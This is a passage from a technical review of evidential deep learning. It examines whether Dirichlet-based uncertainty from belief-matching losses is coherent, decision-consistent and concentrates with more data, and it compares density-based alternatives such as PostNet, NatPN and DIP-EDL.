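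### The defence of tempering

Raising the likelihood to a power is called tempering. Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker developed the standard defence of such updates in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013). They consider an analyst who doesn't trust the likelihood and wants to learn from a loss instead. Their main requirement is that updating on one observation and then another gives the same distribution as updating once on both. They argue that the only coherent rule is then to multiply the prior by exp(−wℓ(π, **y**)), the generalised update that Liu and colleagues apply to evidential networks.

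Tempering meets the requirement. With a flat prior and ν = 100, updating on the label "cat" gives Dir(101, 1), and then updating on "dog" gives Dir(101, 101). Updating on both labels at once also gives Dir(101, 101). But every fixed ν meets the requirement, so the requirement can't be used to choose ν. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) describes the underlying definition of coherence as "restrictive" but the framework as appealing.

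McAlinn and Takanashi accept the rule but interpret its result differently. They reserve "belief posterior" for a distribution that follows from a probability model, and call everything else a "decision posterior", meaning a way of spreading weight over options after seeing the data. After seeing the label "cat", minimising expected loss alone would put all the weight on a "cat" probability of 1. Only the KL penalty keeps the distribution spread out. On this reading, the width of a tempered Dirichlet reflects how heavily the designer chose to penalise departures from the prior.

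They justify the KL penalty by requiring that unrelated problems not affect each other, which suits a model that gives each image its own class probabilities. Their proof has a gap here, because it relies on KL(q ‖ prior) being the only penalty of its family that adds up across independent problems, and the reversed divergence KL(prior ‖ q) adds up as well. Their other axioms still exclude the reversed penalty, because it fails the requirement about grouping data.

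The defence is weaker for belief matching than for a model with one shared unknown. Each vector π_i has only one label, so it has no second observation to group with the first. If the same image occurs twice, the training loss averages its labels, whereas the coherent update adds them.

It also does not determine ν. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore treat calibrating the weight as a necessary part of the method, and cite a bootstrap procedure that sets it so that the posterior's width matches the sampling variability of the estimate. Joo and colleagues instead introduced β to avoid exploding gradients. Ordinary Bayes can produce confident predictions with a small prior. With a prior of 0.01 per class and β = 1, the probability that the second person agrees is again 0.99, but this time the betting prices are consistent with each other, because a person with that prior already expected the two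 labels to match. The general theory gives no reason to prefer the tempered network's narrower distribution.

### Making the same decisions as the best classifier

In learning theory, the Bayes classifier is the rule that picks the class with the highest true probability. At an input where the true class probabilities are η(x) = (0.6, 0.4), it is wrong 40% of the time, but no other rule does better. Its overall error rate is called the Bayes risk. Despite the name, neither idea involves a prior or a posterior.

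Zhang (2004) points out in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* that minimising the error rate directly is typically NP-hard, so practical methods minimise a smoother surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if the error rate approaches the Bayes risk whenever the surrogate's expected value approaches its minimum.

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) prove that, for two classes, a small excess in the surrogate loss guarantees a small excess in the error rate precisely when the loss is classification-calibrated. A loss is classification-calibrated if, wherever one class is more probable, forcing the classifier to favour the other raises the lowest expected loss it can reach. For example, with the exponential loss used by the AdaBoost algorithm, at an input where one class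 has probability 0.6, forcing the classifier to favour the less likely class raises the lowest expected loss from 0.980 to 1.

Calibration of this kind concerns decisions and is weaker than getting probabilities right. Logistic regression's loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines are both Bayes-consistent, and Zhang works out the ideal output for each. For logistic regression it is log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the probability of the positive class, so η can be recovered from the output. For the hinge loss it is +1 or −1, and a probability of 0.51 produces the same output as 0.99.

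Belief matching with a uniform prior passes the test because its ideal output, α₀ + νη(x), adds the same number to every class, so the most probable class keeps the largest parameter. The differences between class probabilities shrink to ν/(S₀ + ν) of their true size. For η(x) = (0.6, 0.4), a prior of ones and ν = 1, the output is (1.6, 1.4) and the predicted probabilities are 0.533 and 0.467.

The excess expected loss from a wrong decision also has an exact value. It is β times the output's divergence from Dir(α₀ + νη(x)), and among outputs that do not favour the correct class, it is smallest when two parameters are equal. The table gives the results for this input.

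| Training loss | Ideal probability of the likelier class | Extra loss for failing to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching, β = 1 | 0.533 | 0.0094 |
| Belief matching, β = 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.0199 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.600 | 0.0201 |

The extra loss is positive in every row. For belief matching, it is positive at any input where one class is more probable than all the others, because the optimum is unique and the loss grows without limit as parameters approach zero or infinity. With β = 1, a wrong decision in this close case adds only about half as much loss as it does under cross-entropy. The bound has no advantage over an ordinary softmax on this criterion, since cross-entropy is also consistent and recovers η(x) without shrinkage. The argument does not extend to the masked loss of 2018, which has no finite optimum when the label is certain.

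*On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) extends the theory to any number of classes. It proves that calibration is necessary and sufficient for consistency when the family of classifiers grows until it includes every permitted function. A particular network trained on a finite dataset does not meet this condition. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal) examines restricted families, for which this kind of consistency can be of limited value.

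### An unequal prior can flip the decision

Keep the same input, with η(x) = (0.6, 0.4) and ν = 1, but change the prior to (1, 2). The ideal output is now

(1, 2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.4) = (1.6, 2.4).

Its mean is (0.4, 0.6), so the classifier picks the second class although the first is more probable. Unlimited data would not correct the mistake, because this solution exactly minimizes the expected loss.

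A larger pseudo-count reduces the problem. The first class is chosen once 0.2ν exceeds the prior's advantage of 1 for the second class, which requires ν above 5. At ν = 100 the output is (61, 42) and the decision is correct. The decision can still be wrong when the class probabilities are closer. With η(x) = (0.504, 0.496), for example, the output at ν = 100 is (51.4, 51.6). Such mistakes add little error: at any input, at most the difference between the two prior parameters, divided by ν.

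Unequal priors occur in practice. Liu and colleagues mention MERIT, a method for staging liver fibrosis that sets the prior in proportion to class frequency in the training data. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, a prior of total strength 2 would be (0.2, 1.8). With ν = 1, the ideal network would never diagnose the disease, because even a certain case produces only (1.2, 1.8). With ν = 10, it would diagnose the disease only when the true probability is above 0.58, and with ν = 100, only when it is above 0.508. This prior counts the rarity of the disease twice, because the true class probabilities already take it into account.

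Since the formula for the optimum is known, the distortion is easy to undo:

η(x) = (α − α₀)/ν.

In the flipped example this gives (1.6 − 1, 2.4 − 2) = (0.6, 0.4), the true probabilities. Whether the loss counts as consistent therefore depends on how one reads the output. Tewari and Bartlett call a loss calibrated if some rule extracts the right class from its output. Their example is a mirror-image version of the squared hinge loss. Its ideal output always has the wrong sign, but the loss becomes consistent when the user reverses the decision rule. By their definition, belief matching remains calibrated under an unequal prior, although the usual rule of choosing the class with the highest mean does not always give the right class.

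A trained network's total will rarely be exactly S₀ + ν, so one would divide by the actual class evidence, S − S₀, to make the corrected probabilities add up to one. That ratio becomes unstable on an unfamiliar image with almost no evidence, where the prior's moderating effect would have been most useful.

### Concentration on the truth

In the coin example, the posterior was much narrower after 2,000 tosses than after two, because every toss gave information about the same unknown. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (Wang and Blei, 2017) proves a variational counterpart of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that variational posteriors can narrow in the same way.

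Wang and Blei divide the unknowns in a model into global and local ones. In a model that sorts data points into clusters, the positions of the cluster centres are global, and the cluster to which each point belongs is local. The number of local unknowns grows with the dataset, while the number of global unknowns stays fixed. For the global ones, the theorem assumes that the data come from some true value and imposes three main conditions:

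- The prior gives positive density to values near the truth.
- Some statistical test can separate the truth from any value a fixed distance away, with an error rate that falls to zero as data accumulate.
- Near the truth, the variational log-likelihood (the ordinary log-likelihood with the local unknowns replaced by their best approximation) approaches a quadratic curve that becomes steadily sharper.

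Under these conditions, plus some technical ones on the approximating family, the variational posterior for the global unknowns concentrates at their true values. This holds even for a crude approximation that treats all the unknowns as independent, because a distribution concentrated on one point has no dependence to capture. Before it converges, the independent approximation can still be too narrow. Wang and Blei prove that in the Gaussian case it recovers the correct centre but underestimates the spread.

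Belief matching has no global unknown to which the theorem could apply. The class probabilities π_i are local, with one vector per image, and the prior is fixed. All images share the network's millions of weights, but in this model the weights are only parameters of the approximation q and have no prior or posterior.

The conditions also fail for the individual π_i. Suppose the chance of the label "cat" for one image is either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal prior probability. The best guess from that image's single label is wrong 40% of the time. Adding a million other images to the dataset doesn't change this, because the model treats each image's class probabilities as unrelated to the others'. With a flat prior and β = 1, the exact posterior after "cat" is Dir(2, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.236 regardless of the dataset's size.

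Newer theorems allow the number of unknowns to grow. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, prove a version for finite samples in a broad class of models with latent variables. But a posterior still cannot concentrate when the model has only one label per unknown and no connection between the unknowns.

More data can still improve the network's predictions, but the width does not reflect the improvement. Liu and colleagues concede that evidential uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They classify it as "distributional" uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights, which a single trained network does not represent.

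A designer could force concentration by making ν grow with the size of the training set, so that the ideal output Dir(α₀ + νη(x)) narrows around η(x). However, the designer would be choosing the rate of narrowing, and it would be the same for common and rare kinds of image. This would also break coherence, which requires ν = 1. The table lists the conditions for each property when the likelihood is categorical and the KL term covers every class.

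| Property | Does belief matching have it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with Bayes' rule | On training images only | β = 1, and the network fits each label's exact posterior |
| Decision consistency | Yes, for any fixed β | Equal prior parameters, or a decision rule that subtracts the prior; a sufficiently flexible network that reaches the minimum expected loss |
| Concentration on the truth | Not for any fixed β | ν must grow without limit, and the network's estimate of η(x) must converge |

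## Does the learned uncertainty shrink as training data grows?

The learned uncertainty does not shrink as training data grows if the KL weight is fixed. The optimum α₀ + νη(x) does not depend on the number of training examples, so an ideally trained network outputs a Dirichlet of the same width after a thousand examples as after a billion. Critics of evidential deep learning have made this point since 2022, although some of their theorems prove less than they appear to. Defenders mostly accept the point and argue about what the width is supposed to mean.

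### One photograph with 1,000 labels

Suppose a two-class training set contains the same photograph 1,000 times, with 700 labels for class A and 300 for class B, and the prior is flat. If all the copies share one unknown vector π, Bayes' rule adds the counts to the prior and gives Dir(701, 301). The probability of A has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.014. Training with the bound at β = 1 leads to Dir(1.7, 1.3) instead, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

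The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of labels, keeping the share of A at 70%.

| Labels | Exact posterior | Its standard deviation | Standard deviation at the loss minimum, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| 100 | Dir(71, 31) | 0.045 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | Dir(701, 301) | 0.014 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | Dir(70001, 30001) | 0.001 | 0.248 | 0.045 |

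With β = 0.01, the width happens to be right for 100 labels, but it is about three times too narrow for 10 and about three times too wide for 1,000. The same network can therefore be overconfident about rare inputs and underconfident about common ones.

This happens because the training loss includes a KL term for each of the 1,000 examples. For one shared unknown, the negative ELBO has 1,000 likelihood terms but only one KL term. Both losses are easy to evaluate, in nats, for the two candidate outputs.

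| Output | Sum of likelihood terms | One KL term | Total with one KL term | Total with 1,000 KL terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(701, 301) | 611.4 | 2.8 | 614.2 | 3,428 |
| Dir(1.7, 1.3) | 827.6 | 0.07 | 827.6 | 897 |

The narrow distribution has the lower loss by more than 200 nats when there is one KL term, but the wide one has a far lower loss when there are 1,000. More copies of the photograph would not change this, because the likelihood terms and the KL penalties grow at the same rate.

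Setting β to 1/1,000 would restore Dir(701, 301) exactly. But a second photograph with only ten labels in the same training set would need β = 1/10, and a loss normally has only one KL weight. Most datasets also contain each image only once, so counting labels would first require deciding which images are similar enough to share them.

### Two requirements and a faulty proof

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, traced the problem to this same cause: there is one prior per training example instead of one for the whole dataset. They analysed repeated observations of a single input, which they describe as coin tossing, and set two requirements for the distribution that minimises the loss after N tosses:

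- Its expected uncertainty must never rise as N grows, and must fall at some point.
- It must converge to a point mass at the true probability.

Their first theorem concerns losses with no KL term. Log loss and squared error are convex, so averaging either over a spread-out distribution never gives a lower value than evaluating it at the mean. A point mass at the observed frequency therefore minimises the loss for any N. The optimum puts all its weight on 0.7 after both 7 heads in 10 tosses and 700 heads in 1,000. This violates the first requirement and explains why every method of this kind needs a regulariser.

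The other two theorems add the KL term with a flat prior. In the second, a KL weight above a certain threshold violates the convergence requirement. In the third, a small enough weight makes the optimum a point mass again, whatever the sample size.

Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0 when it is −∞. With a flat prior, the KL term is a constant minus the entropy, so it is infinite for a point mass. A point mass therefore cannot be optimal at any positive weight, and the third theorem fails. The second theorem's conclusion still holds in a stronger form. Because the optimum has a fixed target, it does not converge to a point mass for any fixed positive β, with no threshold.

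For the categorical likelihood, the first requirement also fails at every β if variance is the measure of uncertainty. After one toss of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the observed frequency of heads can only be 0 or 1. With β = 0.01, the loss minimum is then Dir(101, 1) or Dir(1, 101), with a standard deviation of 0.010. As tosses accumulate, the frequency settles near 0.7 and the standard deviation more than quadruples, to 0.045.

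The simulations in the 2022 paper are weaker support than its algebra for the conclusion that uncertainty does not shrink with more data. For a fair coin, squared error and a KL weight of 1, Bengs and colleagues report that the entropy of the optimum, measured over 1,000 bins, falls from 9.6 bits with 10 tosses to 3.2 bits with 100,000, so uncertainty does shrink in their table. With one KL term per toss, as in their formulas, the entropy would stay above 9.9 bits. The reported values are close to those from a single KL term for the whole dataset, which is the correct Bayesian arrangement.

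They also consider lowering the KL weight as N grows, but object that something external to the learner would again be controlling its uncertainty.

### A single label carries no information about width

The 2022 results cover particular losses, so a better loss could still exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) tried to settle whether one does in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* by extending the theory of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule for ordinary probabilities is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper.

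For second-order predictions, the forecaster's belief is a distribution Q over probability vectors. The forecaster reports some distribution R, sees one label k and incurs a loss L(R, k). Write m for the mean of Q. Averaging first over π and then over the label gives

expected loss = Σ m_k L(R, k),

which depends on the belief only through its mean.

The beliefs about the two coins from the beginning, Dir(2, 2) and Dir(1001, 1001), both have a mean of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss under either belief. The same report is therefore best for both forecasters, and no choice of loss can make honest reporting uniquely best for each. Under belief matching with β = 1 and a flat prior, both do best by reporting Dir(1.5, 1.5), which neither of them believes.

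This rules out strictly proper rules for one label at a time. The 2023 paper claims a stronger theorem, that a loss cannot be proper even in the weaker sense if it meets either of two sets of conditions. The first set requires the loss to be almost continuous, and to be lower for a label exactly when the reported mean probability of that label is higher. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean meets both conditions, but it is still proper because an honest report always has the right mean. The proof needs a belief that satisfies a certain inequality, and no belief does so for the Brier score, because a positive probability would have to be less than half of itself.

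The difference matters little in practice. A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper, like this one, gives a forecaster no reason to report the right width. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that their two sets of conditions do not cover every loss, and they word their conclusion cautiously.

The restriction to one label matters because a loss computed on pairs of labels from the same π could distinguish Dir(2, 2) from Dir(1001, 1001). The first gives two heads a probability of 0.30, and the second gives 0.25. Standard classification datasets do not contain such pairs.

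Shen and colleagues object that the 2023 result has limited scope, because a network can instead be trained by minimising its divergence from a target distribution over π. That is a fair point about distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce the varied predictions of many, but it does not help belief matching. The belief matching loss can be rewritten as a divergence from Dir(α₀ + ν**y**), but that target contains only the prior, a constant and one label.

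### Comparing with networks trained on fresh data

Judging whether a learned distribution has the wrong width requires a reference to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose one that needs no prior. If many training sets of size N were drawn from the same source and an ordinary classifier were trained on each, the distribution of the classifiers' predictions at an input x would be the reference distribution at x. For the photograph with a 70% chance of label A, the ordinary prediction is the observed frequency of A. Over repeated sets of 1,000 labels, its standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, almost the same as that of the exact posterior.

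Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it changes with the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It also does not capture bias, because the spread is small when every retrained network makes the same mistake. It is still a reasonable standard for the part of uncertainty that comes from a finite sample.

They prove three results for classification. If the loss depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, as log S − log α_y does, then many Dirichlets minimise it equally well, so the training data do not determine S. If the loss is an average of a convex loss over the Dirichlet, with no regulariser, a flexible enough network can minimise it with a point mass at every training input. If a KL term to a fixed prior is added to that average, then for any source of data there is some KL weight and some input at which the learned distribution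 differs from the reference.

That last statement is weak because it allows a weight of zero and establishes only that a bad choice of weight exists. In the example of the single photograph, β = 1/1,000 gives a width very close to the reference. A stronger objection is that the exact optimum assigns the same S to every familiar input, while the spread among retrained networks is generally larger where data are scarce, so one fixed weight cannot match the reference everywhere.

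In their proof, Jürgens and colleagues usefully rewrite the KL penalty as a limit on the total estimated uncertainty across all training points, which they call an "uncertainty budget". The designer sets the size of this budget through β, and the data can influence only how the network distributes it.

Their experiment used a single input x between 0 and 1, with training data only in the lower half. The true probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 over that half. They trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 points, and estimated the reference by resampling the training set 100 times. Without a regulariser, the averaged loss produced almost no spread. With β = 0.01, the spread was wider but still far from the reference, especially in the half with no data. Changing the KL weight between 0 and 0.5 did not substantially reduce the distance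 from the reference in either half.

They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points from different random starting weights. Without the KL term, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs under the averaged loss, and varied widely from run to run under the loss that depends only on the mean. Adding the KL term largely fixed both problems, which suggests that its main benefit is to stabilise the optimisation.

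### Larger training sets in practice

A real network does not reach its ideal optimum exactly, so the formula alone can't show how uncertainty behaves in practice. Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on subsets of different sizes and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out test images. Accuracy rose with training set size, while mutual information stayed almost constant. They saw the same pattern on artificial two-dimensional data.

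The evidential score was about as low for the network trained on few images as for the one trained on many. A useful measure of ignorance should be higher for the first network, because it makes more mistakes on new images. A hospital that doubled its collection of scans could not use the average score to judge whether the new data had helped.

Shen and colleagues also found that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on the KL weight β, but the estimate is nearly right when β is small enough. For a label that is A 70% of the time, the true entropy is 0.611 nats. The ideal network estimates 0.545 with β = 1, 0.597 with β = 0.1 and 0.609 with β = 0.01. This criticism is therefore less serious than the one about sample size, which applies whatever fixed weight is chosen.

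### Total concentration as an energy

If the width says so little about the amount of data, it is puzzling that these networks often detect OOD inputs well. The comparison that Shen and colleagues draw with energy-based detectors offers an explanation. For an ordinary classifier with logits f_k, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)).

Belief matching sets α_k = exp(f_k), so its energy is exactly −log S. One established energy-based method adds two penalties to cross-entropy, multiplied by a tuning constant:

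- on familiar inputs, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- on unfamiliar inputs, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The designer chooses the two thresholds, m_in and m_out. In an evidential network with a prior of ones, the target concentration on familiar inputs is K + ν, which corresponds to an energy of −log(K + ν). An input with no class evidence has a concentration of K and an energy of −log K. The distance between these energies is log(1 + ν/K). For ten classes, it is 0.69 with β = 0.1 and 6.91 with β = 0.0001.

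This widening gap explains the earlier finding that detection improved as the KL weight β fell over that range. A smaller weight also shrinks the reported uncertainty, even without additional training data. For a familiar image whose label is certain, the ideal mutual information falls from 0.19 to 0.0004 nats between the same two settings. Choosing β for its detection performance therefore also determines the supposed epistemic uncertainty.

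The comparison is close but not perfect. The energy penalties act only on inputs on the wrong side of a threshold, while the evidential loss also pulls concentration down when it is too high. Belief matching also lacks the second penalty, so the energy interpretation explains why a gap is useful but not why the gap appears in networks that were never trained on OOD examples.

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of network weights. Many networks could fit a small training set, and fewer remain plausible as data accumulate, but one trained network does not represent the alternatives. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, trains many networks on subsets of the data and then trains one network to imitate the spread of their predictions.

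### Calling it distributional uncertainty

Two papers from 2026 accept the main criticism but defend the method on other grounds. Liu and colleagues interpret the width of the Dirichlet as distributional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about π once the network's weights are fixed. On this view, its failure to vanish with unlimited data is not a defect, because the score does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

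Their mathematical support is an approximation for mutual information. For large x, the digamma function satisfies ψ(x + 1) ≈ log x + 1/(2x). Substituting this into the formula for the average entropy cancels the logarithms and leaves

mutual information ≈ Σ m_k/(2α_k) − 1/(2S) = (K − 1)/(2S),

since m_k/α_k = 1/S for each of the K classes. Vacuity is also proportional to 1/S when the prior strength is fixed, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it behaves like an established Bayesian measure.

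The derivation assumes that every α_k is large. If the label is certain, the wrong classes stay at their prior value of 1 no matter how small β is, and the factor of one half becomes about 0.42. With ten classes and β = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.041, while the exact value is 0.035. The proportionality to 1/S still holds with the corrected factor.

But the formula links one function of S to another, and the dispute is about whether S changes with the amount of training data. At the optimum, S = S₀ + ν, so the approximation predicts a mutual information of (K − 1)/(2(S₀ + ν)) for any number of training examples. Mutual information is also the measure that stayed flat in the experiment on sample size. The result is therefore consistent with the critics' view, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

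Their experiments have a similar limitation. On test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, vacuity, mutual information and the variance of π all fell as S rose, but this is nearly inevitable because all three are computed from the same Dirichlet. A test on corrupted images was more informative. The three scores rose together as snow, pixelation or noise became more severe, while the epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble of separately trained networks followed a different pattern.

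The disagreement is partly about terminology. Shen and colleagues also use the term "distributional uncertainty", but they class it as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which should vanish on familiar inputs. If the term means only a mismatch between an input and the training distribution, a constant low score on familiar images is acceptable. But then the network has no measure of the uncertainty due to a small training set.

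### Keeping the score as a heuristic

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) models the probability of a click on a search result as the probability that the user looks at its position times the probability that the document there is relevant. Both probabilities are unknown, so each gets a Beta distribution. Training maximises the probability of the observed clicks, averaged over those distributions. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so point masses at the best-fitting values are optimal. The paper concedes that, in theory, its training does not find an appropriate shape for the distributions.

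It keeps them anyway, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that practitioners should treat evidential learning as a useful heuristic and not as exact uncertainty quantification. It adds an entropy bonus and stops training early to prevent the distribution from collapsing to a point. The distribution's width then depends on the size of the bonus and on when training stops.

This arrangement is better than the classifier's loss in one respect, because the standard entropy bonus counts each unknown only once, however many clicks bear on it. The paper does rebalance the bonus between positions and documents before using it. For a single unknown and a bonus weight λ below 1, a normal approximation gives a variance λ/(1 − λ) times that of the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior. The width therefore shrinks as 1/√n, as it should, and only its scale is arbitrary. This supports the diagnosis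 from the 1,000 labels that the trouble comes from repeating the regulariser with every observation.

Jürgens and colleagues are critics, but they allow a similar defence for classifiers. They suggest that the good results in detecting OOD inputs arise because the task only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones. The scores can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when their absolute values are meaningless.

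Within the training distribution, the ideal ranking does not reflect the amount of data either. With two classes and β = 0.01, an ambiguous image ideally gets Dir(51, 51), with mutual information of 0.0049 nats, and a clear one gets Dir(101, 1), with 0.0041 nats. The ambiguous image scores higher even if the training set contains a thousand images like it and only one like the clear image.

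## How can the number of nearby training examples enter the uncertainty?

A fixed KL weight gives every familiar input the same ideal total concentration S. Two kinds of method are designed to correct this while still producing a Dirichlet in a single pass. Density methods estimate the density of training data around an input and convert that estimate into class evidence. Distillation methods train many networks and fit one Dirichlet network to the spread of their predictions.

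### Counting neighbours

Bayes' rule gave the right width for the photograph with 1,000 labels because all the copies shared one vector of class probabilities. Ordinary images have no copies, but they have neighbours. Suppose that all inputs in a small region of volume V around x share the same class probabilities η(x), and write p(x) for the density of inputs. Among n training examples, about n p(x) V fall in the region, and a share η_k(x) of these have label k. Adding these expected counts to the prior gives

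α_k = α₀,k + n p(x) V η_k(x).

The table shows this for two regions with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and a flat prior. The last two columns give the Dirichlet distribution and the standard deviation of the first class's probability.

| Share of the data in the region | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dir(8, 4), 0.131 | Dir(701, 301), 0.014 |
| 0.01% | Dir(1.07, 1.03), 0.284 | Dir(8, 4), 0.131 |

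The distribution narrows where data accumulate and stays wider where they are scarce. In the bound, each region has one KL term, however many examples fall in it. This is equivalent to a separate KL weight for each region, β = 1/(n p(x) V), which a single global weight cannot reproduce.

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, built a classifier on this idea, known as PostNet. It computes the Dirichlet in three steps:

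1. An encoder network maps the image to a short feature vector z.
2. For each class k, a normalising flow estimates the density of z among training images of that class. A normalising flow is a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable.
3. The class evidence is N_k × p(z | k), where N_k is the number of training images in class k. Adding a prior of ones gives the Dirichlet parameters.

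Each density integrates to one, so the total class evidence over the feature space equals the size of the training set. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. If the network raises the evidence near its training data, it must lower the evidence elsewhere, whereas an ordinary evidential network can output large evidence everywhere. Charpentier and colleagues estimate the densities on features instead of pixels because density models of raw images sometimes fail to separate familiar images from out-of-distribution ones.

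*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) simplified the design. Its model, NatPN, multiplies a single density for all classes by the class probabilities from an ordinary softmax, so it needs only one flow even for a thousand classes. However, NatPN also multiplies the density by a constant that scales with the number of feature dimensions, so the size of the training set no longer enters the formula.

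They also prove that NatPN's evidence vanishes far from the training data. Scaling up almost any input without limit drives the density at its features to zero. The theorem requires an encoder with ReLU activations, a density with bounded derivatives, and a condition on the encoder's weights that prevents any feature from becoming constant. This is an advantage over ordinary ReLU networks, which become overconfident in that limit. But pixel values have a maximum, so an unfamiliar photograph is never far away in this sense, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

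### A loss that works against the density

PostNet and NatPN train the encoder and the density together, using a loss that Shen and colleagues show to be equivalent to belief matching with a flat prior. The ideal output on a familiar input is therefore still α₀ + νη(x), with the same ν everywhere. PostNet's KL weight is 0.00001, so ν is 100,000. The class evidence is computed from the density, but minimizing the loss pushes the network to make that density uniform over the training images.

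The network can do this by rearranging its features. Suppose a class has 4,000 training images and no label noise. The evidence reaches 100,000 if the density is 25, which the network can achieve by spreading the images evenly over a region of feature space with volume 1/25. With 8,000 images, the density only needs to be 12.5, so the network can spread them over twice the volume. S is the same in both cases, although the data have doubled. A real flow will not achieve a perfectly even density, so some variation will remain, but the loss penalizes that variation.

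The density can also be high for unfamiliar images if the encoder gives them features similar to those of familiar images, a problem called feature collapse. Shen and colleagues trained PostNet with two-dimensional features so they could plot them. The uncertainty was high in the empty parts of the plane, as intended, but the encoder placed OOD images on top of the familiar ones, where the uncertainty was low.

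In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as OOD inputs, PostNet's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.944. Belief matching, which has no density model, reached 0.975. NatPN's AUROC was 0.178, far worse than chance, so it usually assigned house numbers less epistemic uncertainty than familiar images. Scoring NatPN by the entropy of the Dirichlet density instead raised its AUROC to 0.670.

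### Training the two parts separately

*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* avoids the conflict by training the classifier and the density model separately. Its method, DIP-EDL, sets

α = α₀ + n × density(x) × class probabilities(x).

The classifier can be trained with any loss that recovers the class probabilities, such as cross-entropy, and it can be a random forest instead of a neural network. Carlotti and colleagues interpret evidential training through a Bayesian model and present the formula as a new variational family for that model, but they do not maximise the ELBO over that family. If they did so with a fixed KL weight, the loss would again push n × density(x) towards a constant. The formula avoids this problem because the bound is now used only to interpret the output, not as the training objective.

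Their concentration theorem has two conditions. At a training input, the density estimate must converge in probability to the true density, and the classifier's output must converge to the true class probabilities η(x). The Dirichlet then concentrates on η(x) as n grows. The proof is short. The prior's share of the mean shrinks to nothing, so the mean converges to η(x). The variance of class k's probability behaves like

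η_k(x)(1 − η_k(x)) / (S₀ + n p(x) + 1),

where S₀ is the sum of the prior parameters, and this goes to zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, completes the argument.

The condition on the density is stronger than necessary, because the proof also works if the estimate converges to any positive number. If the density were replaced with 1 everywhere, every input would get n pseudo-counts, and the Dirichlet would still concentrate. The concentration therefore comes from the factor n, and the density only makes its speed vary between inputs.

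The theorem also does not imply that the width matches the classifier's error. Suppose that the density is 1, the true probability is one half, and the classifier's error falls as n^(−1/4), which is slow but satisfies the theorem. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.1 and the Dirichlet's standard deviation is 0.005, so the truth lies 20 standard deviations from the mean. With 100 million examples, it lies 200 standard deviations away, so the distribution becomes more overconfident even as it converges to the truth.

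### Density times n is not a count

The DIP-EDL formula leaves out the volume V. Carlotti and colleagues argue that a small neighbourhood of x holds about n p(x) examples, which is true only if the neighbourhood has a volume of one unit. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units.

If 1,000 people have heights spread evenly between 1.5 and 2 metres, the density is 2 per metre, or 0.02 per centimetre. Multiplying by n gives 2,000 pseudo-counts in metres, twice the number of people in the dataset, but only 20 in centimetres. The effect is far larger for images. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, doubling the unit of brightness multiplies the density by 2^784, or about 10^236. The choice of units therefore controls the uncertainty, as the KL weight did, and the modeller still has to make that choice.

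For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues make this choice through a step meant to prevent numerical underflow. They fit one Gaussian per class to the 640 features in the classifier's last hidden layer, and standardise the log-densities by subtracting the training-set mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the density is the exponential of the standardised value, as their description implies, it equals 1 for an image with an average log-density. With 40,000 training images, such an image would get 40,000 pseudo-counts, as if every training image were a copy of it.

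Unfamiliar images can also get large amounts of evidence. An image five standard deviations below the average receives about 270 pseudo-counts, and the evidence falls to 10, the total strength of the prior, only for an image 8.3 standard deviations below. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so a larger n raises the evidence for these images too. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only inputs from the training distribution.

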